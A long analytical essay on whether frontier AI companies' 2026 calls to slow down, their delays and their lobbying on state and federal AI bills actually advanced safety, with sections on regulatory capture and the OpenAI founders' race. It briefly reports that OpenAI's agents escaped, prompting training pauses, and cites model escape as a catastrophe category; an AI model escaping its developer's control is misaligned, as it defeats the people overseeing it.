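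Altman and Brockman published their statement on the same day. They wrote that OpenAI would give up superintelligence if building it meant that people lost control of their future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, so the idea was older, though the timing makes the statement look like a reply to Amodei. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints.

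### How governments replied

Trump rejected the September call, and Altman responded by suggesting that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI, protect American dominance and keep China out of global AI governance. The criticism had some basis, because the plan seeks China's cooperation on safety but keeps the export controls. To a Chinese official, that could easily look like a request to accept second place.

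The US government did adopt some milder ideas in the White House accord and the incident hotline with China, but neither limits how fast anyone develops AI. The refusals mattered more because Amodei's second step needed government support and his third was impossible without both governments.

### What the companies released

The three leading developers kept releasing models throughout the autumn.

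| Company | Main releases, September to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (from 3 September) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September), Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September, restricted access at first), then a series of Gemini 4 models from mid-October, ending with Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

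Meta and xAI had released Muse Glimmer and Grok 4.6 in August, shortly before this period began.

The most awkward fact for Anthropic is that it released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei had asked everyone to slow down. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on three unnamed sources, says that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 came out three days after that report. Zvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic again had clearly the best model on the market by the time it filed to list its shares in late October.

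Anthropic could answer that it had trained Opus 5.5 before the essay appeared, and that Amodei asked for slower growth in capabilities, not fewer products. The number of releases is a poor measure of pace, since several small updates may add less capability than one new base model. But the reported reason for the release is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call. If Anthropic released Opus 5.5 sooner because of OpenAI's launch, competitive pressure affected its schedule within days of its chief executive asking the industry to resist it.

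Google seems to have slowed down least. One of its executives, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that it was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the same development that led Amodei to ask for a slower pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

### What the companies delayed

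The same companies also held back a good deal of work in 2026. In most cases they gave a reason.

| Delay | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its Mythos-class models from general release | February to June | Own decision, until cyber safeguards were stronger |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks in August | Own incident |
| Anthropic suspends some cyber tests and riskier training | August | Own incidents |
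| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Own incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Its researchers' concerns about the model |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training | November to January or later | Own decision, with no incident behind it |
| Anthropic keeps new frontier models out of capabilities research | 14 days for each model | Own decision |
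| Anthropic holds general releases of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Own decision, until it detects misuse better |

No company presented any of these delays as an answer to a rival's call. OpenAI's were caused by problems with its own models. Anthropic's were mostly voluntary, and the longest came well before the pacing essays. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back the Mythos-class models. During those months, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them.

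The new pre-training delay could also be expensive. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, losing six weeks to a rival could take away nearly a quarter of that period. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay regardless of business conditions. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since its shares rose on the day of the announcement.

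A delay by one company may do little to slow the frontier, even if it sets that company back considerably, because the frontier depends on the fastest developer. Suppose Anthropic would have reached some new capability four weeks before anyone else. A six-week delay then puts that capability off by only four weeks, because a rival gets there in the meantime. If Google would have been first anyway, the delay only makes Anthropic more careful when it gets there. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. These small gaps make a delay a serious competitive disadvantage for Anthropic, but they also limit how much it can slow the frontier unless the others delay too.

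### Could anyone tell that a call caused a delay?

A company that delays a model after a rival calls for a slowdown might have delayed it anyway. To judge whether the call caused the delay, an outsider would need to see the company's schedule from before the call and the reasons its leaders gave each other for changing it. The outsider would also need evidence that the work really stopped. Normally only the company has any of this information.

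*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's latest delay, complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and nobody outside will see pre-training start. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October provides some evidence of the delay. In it, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this sceptical author believes that Anthropic changed something in its schedule.

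The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before the second essay, so that essay announced the delay but can't have caused it. The decision may have followed the first essay. If it did, Amodei took his own advice, which is to his credit, but that isn't a case of one competitor slowing another.

OpenAI's pauses are a better test of a rival's influence. OpenAI paused for about two weeks in August, before Amodei's first essay, and for 11 days in September, after it. Both pauses came soon after its own agents had escaped. The September pause covered more kinds of work, so the comparison isn't exact, but the escapes seem enough to explain both pauses.

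The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a more plausible case of one competitor's call slowing another. Sixteen days earlier, Altman had publicly agreed to pace the frontier, and releasing a model that worried his own researchers would have made his agreement look empty. But the release would also have looked terrible two months after the Hugging Face attack, regardless of what Amodei had written. Only OpenAI's internal discussions could show whether either consideration mattered, and which mattered more.

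Embedded evaluators could create a better record. A developer could give them its training and release schedule every few months, and they could log each change with its date and the reason the developer gave at the time. Records of computing use would show whether a training run had stopped. After a rival called for a slowdown, the evaluators could check whether the schedule moved and whether an incident at the company already explained the change. With such logs from several companies, researchers could compare the delays that followed a call with those in months without one.

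Anthropic has already let an outside group, METR, measure its pace of progress by reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI.

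If that rate continued for a year and the six-week delay stopped all progress while it lasted, Anthropic would work at double speed for 46 weeks and make as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks, or about 21 months, at the old speed. The true figure would be higher, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic would move more slowly than it otherwise might, but still much faster than before it asked anyone to slow down.

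OpenAI has decided to publish its models' perplexity over time, which might make progress at different companies easier to compare. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. But figures from different companies are comparable only if the companies test on the same text and calculate the score the same way. Perplexity can also miss some progress, because training by trial and reward can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it any better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, and its offer is still more concrete than most of what the companies said in September.

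### Did the calls make a difference?

The best evidence that the 2026 calls to slow down had an effect is the contrast with 2023. The earlier letter came mainly from people outside the leading laboratories, which carried on. In 2026, the chief executive of a leading developer made the call, the heads of two rivals backed him publicly, and a third, Hassabis, reportedly did too. OpenAI matched his promise of embedded evaluators on the same day. The two leading developers then accepted delays that probably reduced their sales or their lead, and OpenAI later asked for common limits on its most important future product. Once a company has endorsed pacing, its employees and critics can also cite that endorsement when it next wants to rush a release.

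If the race is an assurance game, as it is in some of the models, credible statements of this kind could be enough to make the companies more cautious. The July letter may also have helped, because executives learned from it that many of their own staff and many of their rivals' wanted a slower pace.

But the companies' conditions show that they were far from a tipping point. In June, Anthropic had promised to slow down only if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called a pledge that never has to be kept. In its prospectus, according to Zvi's reading, Anthropic still treated pacing, apart from embedded evaluators, as something for the whole industry, and warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research. OpenAI wants shared standards so that a cautious laboratory doesn't fall behind. By early December, none of the companies had signed an agreement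 that limits its pace.

Anthropic's November measures go further than its June promise because they apply regardless of what rivals do. But Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

The delays are also disappointingly short by Amodei's own standard. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and it applies to one company. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to less than four weeks. Google's autumn releases show no obvious sign of a slowdown.

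On this evidence, the calls changed what the companies were willing to say and probably made a reckless release more embarrassing. They also seem to have influenced Anthropic itself. There is still no clear case of one developer slowing down because another asked it to. One could come in January if a rival postpones a major training run without having had an incident of its own and lets its evaluators see the original date.

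## Does a competitor's lobbying lead to stronger safety rules?

A law binds every company it covers, including those that ignore a rival's appeal to slow down. AI companies have lobbied on most of the important American bills about frontier AI since 2024. Comparing what they asked for with what became law gives a rough idea of what a safety advocate can achieve by lobbying.

### California's SB 1047

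State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. An early version also created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' annual certifications, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The state could have acted against a careless developer before anyone was harmed.

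Anthropic wouldn't support that version. In a July letter headed "Support if Amended", it asked Wiener to replace enforcement before harm with deterrence, in which companies design their own precautions and are held responsible for them if a catastrophe follows. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said that his August amendments took the company's concerns into account. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and narrowed enforcement before harm, but gave another state agency the power to set binding requirements for auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic (2024) then wrote that the bill could "meaningfully improve our ability to prevent serious risks", and listed what it still disliked.

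Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, but in August 2024 OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, arguing for federal rules instead. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic (2024). Meta, Microsoft and Google also sent lawmakers long letters, and opponents said that the testing requirements would endanger start-ups and open-source developers, The Markup (2024) reported. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would probably have covered, called the decision "a tough call" but said California should pass the bill, according to Fortune (2024).

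Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for risky purposes.

Anthropic got much of what it had asked for, which weakened the bill, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. The amendments may have given the bill its best chance of becoming law, and Newsom might have vetoed a stronger version more readily. But this was the most ambitious of the state bills, and Anthropic, the leading safety advocate, used its influence mainly to reduce what the state could do.

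### The transparency laws that followed

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, required much less. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report their risk assessment results before releasing powerful new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines for breaking a published commitment. It doesn't require audits or let the state block a model.

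Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later. OpenAI had asked him in August to treat companies as compliant if they already followed certain federal or European arrangements. Anthropic's endorsement came late, after the state senate had passed an earlier, narrower version 37–0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). It may still have influenced Newsom, who had vetoed the previous bill, because it is harder to call a law unworkable when a company it covers supports it.

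Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it and many rivals already did, and that without such a law companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Both points are fair, but a law that copies existing practice can't require much. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms. Anthropic also wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own safety framework, according to thezvi, so the law did little to hold it to the pause pledge it dropped in February 2026.

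New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position but worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. One of its sponsors answered that he had written it to exclude them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

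Illinois went slightly further in 2026 with SB 315, which adds independent audits to similar transparency rules. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped pass all three laws. Bullock thinks the Illinois audit rules are well designed but doubts they will work. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write more detailed standards, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome.

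California addressed part of that problem on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and bars those with conflicts of interest. SB 813 creates a voluntary, government-approved tier of auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, but a court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from a model.

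Nine days later Newsom ordered a group of experts to advise on stronger measures, including auditors placed inside frontier developers and a government-verified "kill switch". Amodei's first pacing essay, which called for embedded evaluators, had appeared six days before the order. The timing suggests that the essay influenced Newsom, but the summer's incidents had also given him reason to act, and the order only asked for advice.

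### Preemption and the money behind it

In May 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against the proposal and that this had angered White House staff. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* notes that he wanted a federal transparency standard and accepted that it could override state rules once it existed.

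The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A bipartisan group of state attorneys general had also opposed it, so a vote that lopsided can't have depended on one company. Still, opposing the ban may have been the most useful lobbying Anthropic has done, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 might all have been impossible if it had passed. It also put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since most AI companies were then seeking closer ties with the administration.

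Supporters of preemption tried again later in the year through the annual defence bill, an attempt that LawAI expected to fail. The White House then proposed overriding state laws that impose an "undue burden", a phrase that Just Security says has no established meaning in this area of law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act as a compromise in June 2026. It would have given a federal AI testing centre $100 million a year and let it license auditors and write rules for them. In return, states would have lost the power to specifically regulate AI development for three years. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet but still judged it worse than nothing because its preemption was so broad. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington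 block*, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

Trahan said that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the Great American AI Act. If so, Anthropic did more to win her support by showing what its model could do than by years of warnings. A campaigner outside the industry could not win support this way.

The companies and their executives have also put money into elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who later co-wrote OpenAI's statement on keeping people in control. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE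 Act who was running for Congress.

Anthropic's gift was about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. Meta put another $65 million into its own political campaign but took back $25 million before the November elections, according to a reporter whom thezvi quotes. The remaining $40 million is still twice Anthropic's gift. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It's hard to trace any vote on an AI bill to these sums.

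The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is the only national framework that the companies and the government have agreed on, but it isn't a law and nobody can enforce it in court. It covers a board committee, internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei says that it advocates steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, but he also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The day after the accord, Newsom criticised Trump for not passing comprehensive rules, as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports.

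### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Anthropic made three quite different proposals for federal law in 2026. The company published a framework in June and privately circulated a draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October. Amodei set out five principles for legislation on 30 November.

| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | An independent evaluator publishes a review of the developer's tests and risk reports | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department, and developers may pay them | Government or licensed third parties test and audit, and embedded evaluators work inside each developer |
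| Blocking a model | Government can block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe | A federal judge can halt a model at Commerce's request, if a catastrophe is imminent | Regulators can stop training, internal use or release |
| Limits on pace | None | None | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successor, and safety standards that rise with capability |
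| State laws | They stay unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | States can go further in most areas |

The remaining November principle, risk assessment, would also require developers to disclose serious incidents. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), regulators could extend the waiting period, and a company that followed all the rules would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

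#### The leaked draft

Under the October draft, a judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

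AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin argued that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does. In comments that thezvi reprints in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin explains that the government would have to show a judge that nothing short of halting a model could prevent a catastrophe. The judge would have to consider the harm to the developer but give the government's judgement no special weight. The draft also seemed to stop state courts from suspending dangerous models, which would leave only this route, and it would be very hard to use.

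Bores pointed out that Anthropic had broken the rule it set in June, that Congress shouldn't override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the company's framework. This draft was weaker than the framework. Bullock was more positive, calling it a "pretty reasonable" bill and more than other frontier developers had offered. He said it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did, but he thought it was weaker overall and was surprised that it didn't require auditors to have a licence.

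Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out newer ideas such as pacing. He promised to revise the preemption clause to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said that a court should apply a meaningful standard to blocking, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also pointed to improvements since the summer, including the power to halt a model that a company uses only internally.

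Cimino defended the damage threshold by saying it came from California law. It does appear in California's SB 53, where it helps define the risks that a developer must plan for and report on, but the draft used it to decide when a court could stop a model. As thezvi notes, the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have met the threshold. A high threshold is less of a problem in a reporting rule, because a company can describe a remote risk long before it becomes imminent.

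Anthropic had a reason to fear a government that could stop models at will. On 12 June, the US government had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had to withdraw them for all users until 1 July. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might limit the government's powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. thezvi thinks the episode instead supports giving the government a formal power to halt a model immediately, followed by a quick challenge in court.

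The November principles address many of the complaints, and Amodei says getting them passed will be one of his top priorities. But Bullock observed that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it did none of what the essay describes. In posts reprinted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he predicts the company will keep opposing strong legislation and invites it to prove him wrong by supporting a bill that matches the essay.

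The principles are also too weak for some critics. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI says they would do nothing to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

### The theory behind the capture charge

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). When an industry has few firms, each one gains enough from a favourable rule to justify lobbying for it. The cost is spread across millions of customers, none of whom loses enough to organise against it. Stigler thought that industries therefore usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that one of their main aims is to control the entry of new competitors. They also want to hold back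 substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Bruce Yandle, 1983) explains how rules that serve private interests win public support. When an American town bans the sale of alcohol on Sundays, Baptists support the ban on moral grounds, which makes it respectable. Bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. In AI, critics can accuse one company of playing both roles. A company can do so, since its chief executive may believe every warning he gives and still prefer the version of a rule that suits his company.

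Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a safety law adds $1 per customer to a careful company's costs and $3 to its rivals' costs, and the market price rises by $2. The careful company earns an extra $1 per customer. So the fact that an advocate would have to follow the same law doesn't show that it has nothing to gain.

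### Who can afford a compliance bill?

David Sacks's complaint about compliance costs is part of a wider charge that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that shut out start-ups and open-source models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Suppose a law costs every covered developer $20 million a year in staff, tests and audits. Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $65 billion in the summer of 2026, so the law would cost it about 0.03 per cent of revenue, compared with 40 per cent for a developer with $50 million in annual revenue.

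Thresholds change this a lot. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June framework covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. The table shows the invented $20 million bill as a share of revenue under different rules. It assumes that no smaller developer spends $1 billion on research.

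| Developer | Yearly revenue | No threshold | Compute threshold only | Compute and size thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Growing laboratory that trains large models | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Small laboratory that trains one large model | $50 million | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Small company that adapts other companies' models | $50 million | 40% | 0% | 0% |

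A compute threshold protects the small makers of custom models whom Sacks worries about, but it doesn't protect an ambitious start-up. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. Small companies can afford that, and more of them will as chips improve. The size threshold protects these companies until they approach $500 million in revenue and face a new cost of about 4 per cent of that revenue.

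Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state lobbying, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up earning enough to be covered. WIRED replied that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Mistral have each raised billions and may eventually earn that much. The research-spending test could cover such companies before they have much revenue, but a company spending $1 billion a year on research can afford $20 million for safety.

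Some of the measures Amodei wants would not impose a fixed cost. If a waiting period cost each developer 1 per cent of its revenue, the largest would lose $650 million and the small laboratory, if covered, would lose $500,000. Amodei says that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and a waiting period fits that description. Rules that mostly require documents and audits fit it less well unless small companies are exempt.

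Kahn answers Sacks by comparing AI to restaurants. San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily, and large chains find the rules easier to follow, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that a rule can favour large firms somewhat and still be worth having. It doesn't show that AI would stay as competitive, because a new frontier model costs far more to build than a restaurant.

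A law that exempts small firms can still give a large company a way to raise its large rivals' costs. Anthropic already publishes detailed risk reports and has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring both would cost it little extra, while xAI or Meta might have to build a new department. But a law that made careless companies match careful ones would have this effect even if a disinterested official had written it, so the advantage to Anthropic is not by itself a reason to reject the rule.

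Companies that lobby against rules have interests too. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz would benefit if states couldn't regulate AI, and Stigler's theory applies equally to an industry that lobbies to block a rule and one that lobbies for it. Sacks's warning that a licensing agency would create long queues and slow America down against China may be right, but it needs the same scrutiny as Amodei's warnings.

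### The dispute over open-weight models

The charge of regulatory capture is hardest to dismiss for open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block or reverse a release, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, or prevent them from removing its safeguards. Regulators would therefore have to be confident about an open model before its release, so a rule that treats all models equally on paper could be much stricter for open ones in practice.

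This was already an issue with SB 1047. Wiener amended it so that developers had to keep a shutdown switch only for models still under their control, but open-source developers continued to object. Free open-weight models compete with the closed models that companies sell access to, much as margarine competed with butter.

The argument sharpened in June 2026, when Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distillation, or using Claude's answers to help train its own models. Some researchers told WIRED that Anthropic's real aim was to get Chinese open-weight models banned, which would leave thousands of American businesses looking for a replacement. Such a ban would closely match Sacks's description, because Anthropic would gain customers without taking on any new duty, but Amodei's five principles don't include a ban.

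Fernandez says that none of the state bills Anthropic has endorsed singles out open models, and that the rules should depend on what a model can do. Amodei says he wants to "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. Sacks writes that Amodei believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks himself believes it is too powerful to centralise. Both distributing and centralising it are dangerous, and a capability threshold can't settle which is worse. A useful compromise might require extra tests only for open models that could give substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack.

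### Evidence on companies' influence

Little research directly examines how AI companies affect policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture American regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Most of their worries concerned capture that leads to no regulation, weak regulation or too much emphasis on some policy goals, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's charge. However, the interviews record experts' impressions and can't show whether a company changed any particular law.

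Documents can sometimes link a company's lobbying to changes in a rule. Time's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) found that several changes OpenAI had asked European officials for later appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved. At the time, OpenAI's chief executive was publicly calling for global AI regulation. The record on SB 1047 is similar in one respect, since Anthropic's July letter asked for weaker enforcement and the August amendments weakened it.

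What the laws cover also shows the companies' influence over the agenda. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish safety frameworks, a kind of document that Anthropic introduced in 2023. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share that focus, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. WIRED reports that voters are more likely to raise lost jobs, data centres and the effects of chatbots on children. No frontier developer has run a comparable campaign for state laws on those issues.

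## Does entering the race to promote safety make the race faster?

Anthropic's influence on legislation depends heavily on the models it builds, as Lori Trahan's response to Mythos showed. Critics object that gaining influence this way makes the race faster, because an advocate has to build frontier AI to be heard and so becomes another strong competitor. Frontier models are expensive, so the advocate must also sell them, which gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

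Defenders of entering the race usually make three claims:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not a careful developer builds it.
2. A careful developer at the frontier gains influence, research access and evidence about the risks that it couldn't get elsewhere.
3. The speed it adds to the race is small compared with these gains.

Amodei combines these arguments in his September essay, writing that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is reckless, and that Anthropic has sought "a middle way". The defence also assumes that the developer will still be careful after years of competing. Four companies have entered the race citing safety, and their histories provide a test of these claims.

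### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His answer was "almost definitely not", so he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". This email and many others between OpenAI's founders became public through a lawsuit Musk brought against the company in 2024.

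Musk gave the jury a more personal account, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist". Musk then wanted to create an open-source nonprofit, which he saw as the opposite of Google.

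OpenAI was competing with DeepMind from its first day. On the morning of the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his researchers large counter-offers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk showed what the race models call high enmity towards DeepMind two months later, when he wrote that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", whose progress was causing him "extreme mental stress".

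By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, was telling Musk that a company building safe AI needed the best results in the field every year, and that OpenAI should expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, the company had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

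The emails also show OpenAI helping the rival it was meant to hold back. Sutskever reported, with some pride, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms for a prominent result. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's company Tesla, warned in 2018 that a lab that lacked the money to compete with Google might be making things worse by publishing research that Google could copy for free.

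The founders had thought about the danger. Greg Brockman wrote in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI wouldn't destroy the world in a close race. But in the same email he planned for custom hardware, a massive data centre and a staff of 900. The founders had also begun to distrust each other. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure he wanted could make him the AI dictator they had founded OpenAI to prevent. If the founders couldn't agree within two years on which of them could safely be in charge, outsiders had little reason to assume the company would stay careful.

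### What the lawsuit settled

Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that Musk's real concern had been winning the race with Google, as The Journal's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* reports.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk called the timing a technicality and promised to appeal.

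The case didn't test the acceleration objection either, because the judge had told the lawyers not to get sidetracked by AI's dangers. Stuart Russell's testimony came close to addressing it. He said the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, SecurityWeek reports. He also said leaders of AI laboratories, including one at Google DeepMind, had told him they were in a race they couldn't pull out of, according to PC Gamer. Musk's side was paying Russell $5,000 an hour, but he has made similar arguments unpaid. If the leaders meant what they told him, each new laboratory makes it harder for the others to slow down and then can't slow down itself.

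### What Anthropic said about the frontier

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and several had helped to start the boom in language models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) credits members of its founding team with leading the work on GPT-3 and with the research showing that models improve predictably with size. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei argued while at the company for scaling up language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately. The lead was meant to give the company time for safety work.

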